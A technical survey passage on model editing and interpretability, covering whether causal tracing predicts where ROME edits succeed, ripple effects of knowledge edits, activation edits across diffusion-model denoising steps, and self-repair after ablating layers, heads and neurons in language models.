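The agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLPs and applied ROME at nine layers, one at a time. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with a strong tracing effect.

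Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits to the layers that editing methods normally change worked even though many facts appeared to be stored elsewhere.

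A ceiling effect explains part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was most informative for an editing task that used the noisy input from causal tracing, but that task has little practical use.

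Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is consistent with how the residual stream works, since an edited layer can add enough to it to override the other layers' contributions. It also fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. If so, an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the original fact.

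In the dome example, suppose the original weights had been (0, 0), so that the layer stored nothing about domes or walls. The same formula would still give the dome a value of 7 and leave the wall at 0. To succeed, a rank-one edit requires a key that distinguishes the subject from others and later layers that respond to the new value. Its success is evidence of both, but not evidence that the layer stored the old fact.

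In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with temporary edits that make a model more truthful. They used a standard method to pick the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Simple edits to these heads worked much better than the same edits to random heads, which would suggest that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads, but the advantage often disappeared when they used training to find the best edit for each set. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked about as well as training the whole model. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling one fact, but the experiment shows that even an edit to a single head can succeed in several unrelated places.

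Comparing edits at many positions gives better evidence than a single successful edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared positions in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They edited 500 facts at once using MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. Edits worked best at the last word-piece of the subject's name and much less well after it, as in ordinary language models. Masked diffusion models can read the whole sentence at every position, so the best position could have been elsewhere. The difference between positions suggests that both kinds of model make information about the subject available for lookup at the end of its name.

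As of 2026, causal tracing identifies a useful region of the model, but not the exact layer that holds a particular fact or the best one to edit. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so they chose layers by trying them out. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that tracing can also place a single fact at different layers depending on the wording of the prompt, such as layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location.

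### Whether related facts change too

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and no longer say that a bus is the fastest way to get there from Seattle. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. It contains real recent facts and invented ones, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions whose original answers the model knew.

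The table uses their example of giving the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The first column of figures gives ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL. The second comes from *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 edits to well-known subjects with AlphaEdit, a newer method that allows only changes that don't affect a sample of existing keys. The two tests used different edits, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

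| What the question tests | Example | ROME, 2023 | AlphaEdit, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| A further fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 48.2% |
| Reaching the subject indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 0% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 59.7% |

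The failures show that edits often change a model's answers about related facts without making them correct. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they avoided answering or gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer.

The models could often draw the right conclusions when the prompt stated the new fact. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. So the problem comes at least partly from how the weight edit adds the fact.

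The likely explanation is that ROME stores the new value under a key, the activation at the end of Prince's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, so the edited layer may never receive the key. Even if the model works out that the founder is Prince, it may do so after the edited layer, too late to look up the new value. The direction of a fact matters for the same reason. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and a sentence that starts from Seattle and asks for its landmark need separate edits.

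Newer results point to the same weakness. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions in their test have answers that appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying. On questions about consequences whose answers don't appear there, an unedited 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.2%, and MEMIT raised this to 12.7%. Their method, which trains a second network to adjust weight updates so that the model can also answer questions about consequences, reached 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. These scores are low partly because the small model often lacks the other facts a question requires. On a new test built around well-known places and people, the method scored 64.0% on familiar kinds of question and 17.7% on the least familiar ones.

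Making edits spread further can also make them spread to the wrong facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that the model had previously got right and that should have stayed the same. Edits spoiled these facts more often when their keys were close to the edited key. They improved their measures of both problems by at least 7% by planning the new values for related facts together and refusing edits that looked likely to fail.

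Training a model on text can implant a fact more deeply than editing a chosen layer. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether models apply an implanted fact to distantly related questions, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally like facts they already knew. Edits aimed at specific weights failed to implant facts this deeply. Training on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, presumably because they present it in many contexts and so attach it to more than one key. Even then, facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile, and the researchers could still distinguish the model's internal representations of them from those of genuine knowledge.

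## Editing inside diffusion models, which run the same network many times

A diffusion model runs the same network, with the same weights, at every step of turning noise into a picture. An edit to one of its layers has to persist through the later layers of the same step, as in a GAN, and then through all the steps that follow.

### Steps as a second kind of depth

Training mixes a picture x₀ with noise n,

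x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · n

and teaches the network to predict n from the mixture x_t and the step number t. The number α_t is close to 1 when the picture is nearly clean and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. To make a new picture, the model begins with pure noise at a high t, often 1,000, and counts down to 0.

A network of 16 layers that runs 50 times computes 800 layers in a row. Each step passes only the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1} to the next and discards the network's activations, so an edit at one step can affect the next only by changing that image. The prompt, if there is one, enters again unedited at every step, much as StyleGAN's latent code enters at every layer.

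### An edit that nearly cancels itself

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, worked out what happens to the picture when an edit changes the network's noise prediction ε. If the model adds no fresh noise along the way, each step computes

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P + D

P = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

D = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

P is the current prediction of the finished picture. D adds back some of the predicted noise, so that the picture has the right amount of noise for the next step.

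Suppose an edit raises ε by Δ. This lowers P and raises D. Let β_t = 1 − α_t/α_{t−1}, which measures how much noise the step covers. The total change in x_{t−1} is then

(√(1 − α_t − β_t) − √(1 − α_t)) / √(1 − β_t) · Δ

The step subtracts Δ from the image and then adds nearly all of it back as noise. The numbers under the two square roots differ only by β_t, so these two changes almost cancel when the steps are small.

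The table shows this calculation for α_t = 0.5 and Δ = 1. The large step covers as much noise as 25 small ones, as when a model generates a picture in 40 steps instead of 1,000.

| Change in x_{t−1} | Small step (β_t = 0.01) | Large step (β_t = 0.22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through P | −0.711 | −0.802 |
| Through D | +0.704 | +0.598 |
| Total | −0.007 | −0.204 |

### Changing only the predicted picture

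To remedy this, Kwon and colleagues run the network twice at every step, once with the edit and once without. They use the edited prediction in P and the unedited one in D, and call this the asymmetric reverse process. In the small step above, the picture now changes by −0.711 instead of −0.007, and the next step starts from the changed picture.

They add a shift to the activations at the bottleneck of a U-Net, a network whose grid shrinks and then grows, as in Stable Diffusion. The bottleneck is where the grid is smallest. Skip connections carry data directly from the shrinking half to the growing half. In their models for 256-by-256-pixel pictures, the bottleneck has 512 channels of 8 by 8 activations, the same size as the layer where Bau and colleagues inserted doors.

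A small second network computes the shift from the bottleneck's activations and the step number. Its training rewards changes in P that, according to CLIP, match a change in wording, such as from "face" to "smiling face", and penalises other changes. Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards and doesn't change the diffusion model's weights.

Kwon and colleagues also tried shifts at the other layers. Shifts at the first six layers hardly changed the picture. Those just before and after the bottleneck produced the intended change but were hard to tune, and those closer to the output caused severe artifacts. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, but it fits what happened in GANs when researchers pasted features into layers near the output.

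At the bottleneck, the same shift had the same effect on different faces. Doubling it strengthened the effect, reversing it produced the opposite expression, and adding two shifts changed both attributes. But a shift to ε itself, optimised for one image, distorted other images.

Eighty people compared the bottleneck edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. The table shows how often they preferred the bottleneck edits.

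| Edit | Image quality | Natural change | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar character, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

The quality column doesn't measure the edit alone, because Kwon and colleagues also add fresh noise in the last steps to sharpen their pictures. They had to train DiffusionCLIP themselves for the smiling and sad faces, where their advantage was largest. They note that their method rarely changes the overall style of a picture or the objects around its main subject.

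### Edits that last without the remedy

The algebra behind the cancellation is correct, but it covers only one step, so it doesn't support Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the finished picture stays the same. Repeating the shift Δ over 25 small steps produces changes that add up to exactly −0.204, the same as the large step, if the network's predictions otherwise stay the same.

The argument would also imply that deleting the network's prediction makes a negligible difference at each step, because the small factor that scales Δ scales everything the network contributes to x_{t−1}. Yet these predictions turn noise into a picture, and they normally do so through a small effect at each step.

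Kwon and colleagues support their conclusion with a test in which they added random noise to ε in both terms and got a picture that looked identical to the original. But the network learned to remove random noise, so later steps would be expected to clear it away. The same expectation does not apply to a shift that corresponds to a feature the network has learned, such as a smile.

Haas and colleagues tested that case on faces in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), adding shifts at the bottleneck and letting them affect both P and D. The edits still worked, and adjusting their strength gave results very similar to those of the asymmetric process. They conclude that the asymmetry amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it, and they dropped it because it requires two runs of the network per step. Their comparison consists of sample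 pictures, but it agrees with the arithmetic, in which the asymmetry makes a shift about 100 times stronger in a small step. The asymmetric process is still used, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

Kwon and colleagues' results also suggest that the effects of an edit accumulate. They trained their shifts on runs of 40 steps, and had to divide each shift by 25 to keep the edit about as strong in runs of 1,000 steps. Using the same shift at every edited step worked almost as well as tailoring it to each step, at least for attributes that are common in the training pictures.

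The bottleneck holds only part of the information about the picture. Haas and colleagues generated two pictures and swapped their bottleneck activations at every step, but kept each picture's own starting noise. This exchanged features such as gender but not the backgrounds. The skip connections bypass the bottleneck, so the later layers still receive details of the original noisy picture. BigGAN has the same kind of limit because the code and class label enter after a swap.

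Some shifts also have large side effects. Haas and colleagues found a direction for glasses by comparing faces with and without them. Adding it raised CLIP's score for glasses by 0.32, but changed the score for age by 0.68 and the score for gender by 0.66. Removing the part of the direction that overlapped with other attributes reduced these side effects to 0.13 and 0.07, but increased the effect on the score for hats from 0.14 to 0.36.

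One can also edit the noisy picture, x_t, directly. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used the network's bottleneck to find directions in which to move x_t at particular steps. Their edit changes x_t itself, which is the only thing passed from step to step, so it doesn't have to carry through later layers within the same step.

### Two attention heads and a unicorn's horn

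Cross-attention heads are the parts of a text-to-image network that bring in information from the prompt. *Patch Explorer* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that lets a user edit the output of a single head. It shows each head's output as a grid of patches that correspond to regions of the picture. The user picks a head, paints over some patches, and sets the range of steps to edit.

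The tool offers two edits. Scaling multiplies the head's output by a chosen number, so a factor of zero ablates the head. Encoding replaces the output with the one the head would give for another prompt, so it works like patching.

With these edits, Grabe and colleagues found that heads 3 and 4 in layer 9 control a unicorn's horn. Scaling both to zero removed the horn, and scaling them up made it more prominent. They had similar effects on other horned animals, so they respond to more than the word "unicorn". With the prompt "Pegasus", encoding "unicorn" at the relevant patches gave the winged horse a horn. Turning down head 7 in layer 8 made Pegasus an ordinary horse.

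The result depends on the steps as well as the attention heads. As Grabe and colleagues encoded "unicorn" for more steps, a horn formed on a horse's head. They made the wings form in a similar way, by gradually extending the range of steps in which the wing attention head contributes.

Grabe and colleagues give worked examples, but no success rate over many pictures and no comparison with random pairs of heads. That comparison would be useful because removing a small, unusual feature might be easy. For the same reason, adding a horn to Pegasus is better evidence than removing one.

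### What early, middle and late steps can still change

An attention head may handle several things at once, so other researchers edit features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations r as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

r ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction in activation space, b is a fixed offset, and most of the coefficients z are zero for any given input. If d₁ is active mainly where pictures contain dogs, researchers can add a multiple of d₁ to the activations and see whether a dog appears.

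*One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a model that can make a picture in one step. The features also worked in its four-step version and in the multi-step SDXL model without further training.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied what edits can do at different steps. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last step. They labeled each feature by comparing where it was active with a segmentation of the finished picture.

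The layout appears very early. For 5,000 prompts, Tinaz and colleagues used features from the first step to predict where each object in the prompt would be. The predictions roughly matched the objects' final regions, with an IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own guess at the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that step. By the middle of the process, the predictions had nearly stopped improving.

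One kind of edit at the bottleneck strengthened the features for a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere. The other kind added a feature for a cartoon, beach or painting look at every position.

| Steps edited | Moving an object to one quarter | Changing the style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 40% | Works at high strength | Changes the layout but doesn't add the style |
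| Next 40% | Fails and distorts the picture | Works and keeps the layout |
| Last 20% | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one middle-step edit, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left. The book stayed where it was, but a tea cup in the top left became a second book. Edits at this stage could change what an existing object became in the later steps, but not how the objects were arranged.

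The failure of early style edits is harder to interpret. The autoencoders for different steps have different dictionaries, so Tinaz and colleagues had to look for the early feature whose label was closest in meaning to the later "cartoon" feature. Style may not be settled that early, as they suggest, or the early feature may not have been a style feature. The last stage is also half as long as the others, so edits there have fewer chances to act, although making them stronger didn't help.

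Early edits required high strength. Tinaz and colleagues suggest two reasons, the skip connections around the bottleneck and a technique called guidance, in which the network runs once with the prompt and once without it at every step. The first reason is plausible, but the second is doubtful. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two runs:

final prediction = with prompt + ω · (with prompt − without prompt)

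If an edit changes only the run with the prompt, guidance multiplies the edit's effect on the final prediction by 1 + ω. If the unedited run without the prompt weakens the edit, it would have to do so less directly.

Kwon and colleagues also edit early. They stop once the model's prediction of the finished image is close to the original, because continuing would degrade the image. Their scale runs from 1,000 down to 0. They edit from 1,000 to 513 for a smile, and from 1,000 to 321 for a larger change, such as turning a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait. Both ranges extend past the first 40% of the process, so the boundaries between stages depend on the edit and the model.

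### How much one step inherits from the last

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a layer's activity carries over from earlier steps. They recorded activations in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, and fitted a linear formula to predict the activations at each point from those at the previous point. The formula explained 67% of the variance.

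An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on all six points spends much of its dictionary on this inherited part. Yeung and colleagues removed it first and trained on what was left. Each of their features then follows the rule

φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

where φᵢ is the feature's direction at point i, Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ is the part inherited from the previous point, and uᵢ is new. This describes mathematically what it would mean for later steps to build on a change. The researchers also switched the prompt partway through generation and could tell from the features at which point the switch had happened.

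However, successive steps may resemble each other because they all process the same prompt and nearly the same picture. High predictability therefore doesn't prove that an edit at one step would follow the same rule. Testing this would require editing a single step and checking whether the later activations change by the predicted amount.

The place where a concept is active can also change during generation. *SharedSAE* (2026) used one dictionary for four attention blocks of SDXL and for all its steps. Activity related to a concept began in the early, downsampling part of the network and shifted towards later blocks as the picture became clearer, and different features replaced the earlier ones. Style concepts were more widely spread. An edit to one block might therefore affect a concept at some steps but not others.

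### Editing diffusion transformers

Tinaz and colleagues expect less leakage around an edit in diffusion transformers than in U-Nets, because the transformers have no long skip connections that bypass the edited block. But shifting one block still leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, and the prompt also enters at other blocks.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single sparse-autoencoder feature can change one part of a picture in diffusion models. Given a request such as "red dress", their method finds the feature whose most active image patches best match the words. It then adds that feature's direction at every step, but only at the positions of the dress. The 1,000 test cases covered changes of colour, material, texture and shape.

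The best results reached 86% of the improvement from a reference edit, which used activations from a picture that already had the requested look. Xu and colleagues chose the most successful strength separately for each case, so a user who has to guess the strength would do worse. Two of their three models make a picture in one step, so an edit in those models has no later steps to affect. Strong edits also change parts of the picture they weren't meant to change. In one example, doubling the strength of an edit to a dress brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the changes outside the dress.

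*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) provides a much clearer test of a single edit at a single step. It studies WaLa, a transformer that reconstructs a 3D surface from scattered points in eight steps of 32 blocks each. Moving the points slightly along the surface could make the output break into pieces. WaLa reconstructed a sphere correctly from one set of 400 points on its surface, but produced about 100 fragments from a nearby set.

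To find the cause, Plattner and colleagues patched activations from the successful run into the failing one, one place at a time. Information about the points enters each block in two places, which gives 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 patches. Only one patch, at the cross-attention output of block 4 in the first step, kept the surface whole. They then tried 19 places in every block, or 4,864 patches, and it was still the only one that fully restored the shape's quality. The other patches that helped were carrying its signal onward.

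The effect of this patch lasts through the seven unedited steps that follow it. Plattner and colleagues explain this as a fork in the process, where the first step places the noisy shape slightly to one side or the other and the later steps amplify the difference until the result is either a sphere or a cloud of fragments.

The content of the patch matters more than its size. Removing 20 directions in which the two runs differed rescued every run tested, while four other changes of the same size failed across thousands of runs. A practical repair, which weakens the smaller components of this one output, prevented 98.3% of failures on a collection of scanned household objects. It prevented 84.6% in a second model, but there the strength was chosen for each object by checking which setting gave a connected surface.

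Patching in the other direction, by putting the failing run's activations at block 4 into a successful run, left the sphere whole. One would expect this if the failure needs two inputs at once. Block 4 at the first step is therefore a good place to prevent the failure, but something else in the failing run must also contribute to it.

### Whether later steps correct an edit or build on it

Later steps preserve some edits and undo others, and the noise level probably explains much of the difference. When x_t is mostly noise, it is compatible with many finished pictures. A small early change can favour some of these over others, and later steps then refine the result. Once enough noise has cleared to fix the layout, an edit that calls for a different layout conflicts with the picture already visible in x_t. This would explain why the book didn't move, and why later steps removed Kwon and colleagues'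 random noise but kept their smile edits.

However, most of these experiments repeat the edit at many steps, which makes persistence hard to judge. If someone adds a smile at 400 consecutive steps, later steps could undo half of each addition and the face would still end up smiling. *Meltdown* avoids this problem because it edits only once. A similar test for pictures would add the smile at only one step and measure how much of the change remains in x_t ten or fifty steps later.

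When an edit removes something, repeated steps can instead undo it. The prompt enters again at every step, so if someone turns off the attention heads responsible for a unicorn's horn for only the first few steps, those heads can respond to "unicorn" at the next step and add the horn. The horn would then return without any other part of the network compensating. Editing the weights prevents this kind of recovery because the changed weights apply at every step. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes methods of this kind that remove unwanted content by recalculating the weights of all the cross-attention layers.

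### What it means for a head to generate a horn

In a GAN, a channel that draws trees runs once per picture. A cross-attention head in a diffusion model runs dozens of times per picture, on inputs that range from pure noise to a nearly finished image. In early steps, its output might determine whether an animal has a horn and where, while in late steps it might only sharpen an edge that other layers could sharpen without it.

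Methods that average over steps can't distinguish these roles. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes one that combines all steps into a single score for how strongly each head responds to each visual concept. Two heads could have the same score even if one matters only at the start and the other only at the end. In WaLa, patching block 4's cross-attention rescued the sphere at the first step but at none of the other seven.

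A causal claim about a diffusion model should therefore specify the steps as well as the layer or head. With Grabe and colleagues' tool, one could already turn off the two horn heads in one short range of steps at a time, for several hundred unicorns, and count the horns. If horns disappear only when the heads are off in early steps, the heads help determine whether there is a horn. If turning the heads off in any single range leaves the horn but turning them off throughout removes it, the other steps can compensate for those in which the heads are off, and no single step generates the horn.

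## Switching off or adding signals in one layer of a language model

Turning off part of a language model may change the output less than that part's own contribution would suggest, because other parts make up for the loss within the same run. Researchers call this self-repair, and they disagree about how it works. Later components may take over the removed part's work, or they may already have been offsetting its effect and stop when it is gone.

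### Two measures of a layer's importance

The last step of a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the score is roughly a sum of contributions from all the layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call one layer's contribution its direct effect:

direct effect = (a / σ) · w

Here a is the layer's output, σ is the number the final normalisation step divides the stream by, and w holds the weights that turn the stream into the chosen word's score. The total effect is the change in that score when one ablates the layer and recomputes all later layers.

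If a layer contributes 2 to the score and nothing else changes, ablating it lowers the score by 2, which is its direct effect. Later layers may also depend on its output and do worse without it, so one would expect the total effect, which includes these later changes, to be at least as large as the direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues tested this on a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the change in the score of the word the model had originally ranked highest. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

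To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect with and without the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs normally lowered the score of the top word, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

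The size of the compensation is the sum of the changes in all later layers. For attention layers in the middle of the network, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a contribution of 2 would lower the score by only about 0.6. For ablations of layer 23, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from MLPs. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after ablations of earlier layers.

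This Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it might train the remaining parts to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can work without that component.

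### Single heads and the final normalisation

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and removing all of them at once is a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead. They used several families of models and ordinary training text in place of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

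If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the response more than made up for the loss, and the score rose after the ablation. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that hardly predicted what removing them would do.

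Part of the repair came from a step that most researchers treat as a technicality. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. A head that supports the predicted word usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which raises the scores that the other components produce. If no later layer responds, the change in the score is

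(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Its last attention heads have no layers after them, so any repair of those heads must come from normalisation. They roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this figure only as an indication, because the percentages for single words were so extreme that they capped them at 0 and 100.

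### Neurons that erase

Some of the remaining repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons, which are in the late MLPs. An erasure neuron lowers the score that an earlier head has raised. When Rushing and Nanda removed the head, the neuron lowered the score less.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten in more than 16% of cases. Small changes in many other neurons, in both directions, largely cancelled out.

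Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They had first assumed that the mechanisms behind self-repair exist for that purpose, but the normalisation effect looks like a by-product of arithmetic that serves another purpose.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best evidence that other components take over comes from a task about names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Eight others, called backup name movers, seem to matter mainly when the first three are switched off.

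*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the backups work. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the nine-layer weight edit in Llama, by contrast, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the individual losses.

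Gong and colleagues then searched for backups without using the known list. They ablated each head once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, then ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was the second time. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

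They also removed the name movers while keeping the heads they had found from changing their normal outputs. The margin fell sharply, which shows that the change in these heads keeps the answer right.

Rushing and Nanda had suggested how later heads could compensate for an ablated one without a dedicated repair system. Several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest one does it and removes the signal that triggers it, so the later ones stay inactive. Ablating the early head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds. In support of this, the backup heads started copying names when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But other kinds of heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have such backups.

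### How a counterweight can look like a repair

Erasure neurons could also make a model appear to repair itself. Suppose a component adds 2 to a score and a later erasure neuron cancels half of that by contributing −1, so the total is 1. Based on the component's direct effect of 2, we would predict a total of −1 after removing it. But the erasure neuron then has nothing to cancel and contributes 0, so the total is 0. This is 1 higher than predicted, which looks like repair even though no component has started doing anything new.

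We can't distinguish this from a backup by removing a component completely. The table compares three invented later components as the earlier component is turned down from 2 to 0.

| Earlier component | Counterweight | Gradual backup | Backup with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (normal) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (halved) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold backup, the gradual backup and the counterweight all rise by 1 when the earlier component drops from 2 to 0. Halving the earlier component to 1 distinguishes the threshold backup, which has not yet changed, from the other two, which each rise by 0.5. Those two differ only in their starting values.

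### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a test of this kind and argue that nothing switches on. They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to answer "True" or "False" to statements. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried more than half of the difference between the two answers.

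Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of values between and beyond its two natural ones. Let a be its activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the core to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, and a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false.

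On this scale, ordinary ablation gives an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the paired false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. The edit therefore adds a strong "false" signal instead of removing information. Replacing the activation with its average comes closer to a dose of 0, but the dose differs from pair to pair.

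At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. They replaced the component's activation with the one from the partner statement, where the core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin between the two answers fell. They call this contribution E and describe it with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

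One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. The line gives the following contributions:

| Dose λ | State of the core | Contribution to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Normal | −1.06 |
| 0 | No difference between true and false | −0.33 |
| −1 | Value from the false statement | +0.40 |

The neuron responds to the core in the same way all along the line, but an experimenter who looked only at the first and last rows might conclude that it had compensated for the edit.

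Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test from the weights alone, picking those that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsehood. The core could influence 81 of them. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, this proportion probably reflects how they chose the components.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have a stronger coupling, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The weights alone therefore partly predict which components will respond most, but not whether they will oppose or support the core.

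### Whether anything switches on

The evidence for a gradual response is good, but it doesn't establish an exact straight line. The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well, and a slightly curved line predicted them better than a straight one. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for the natural range. The main experiment covers only one task and one word of output.

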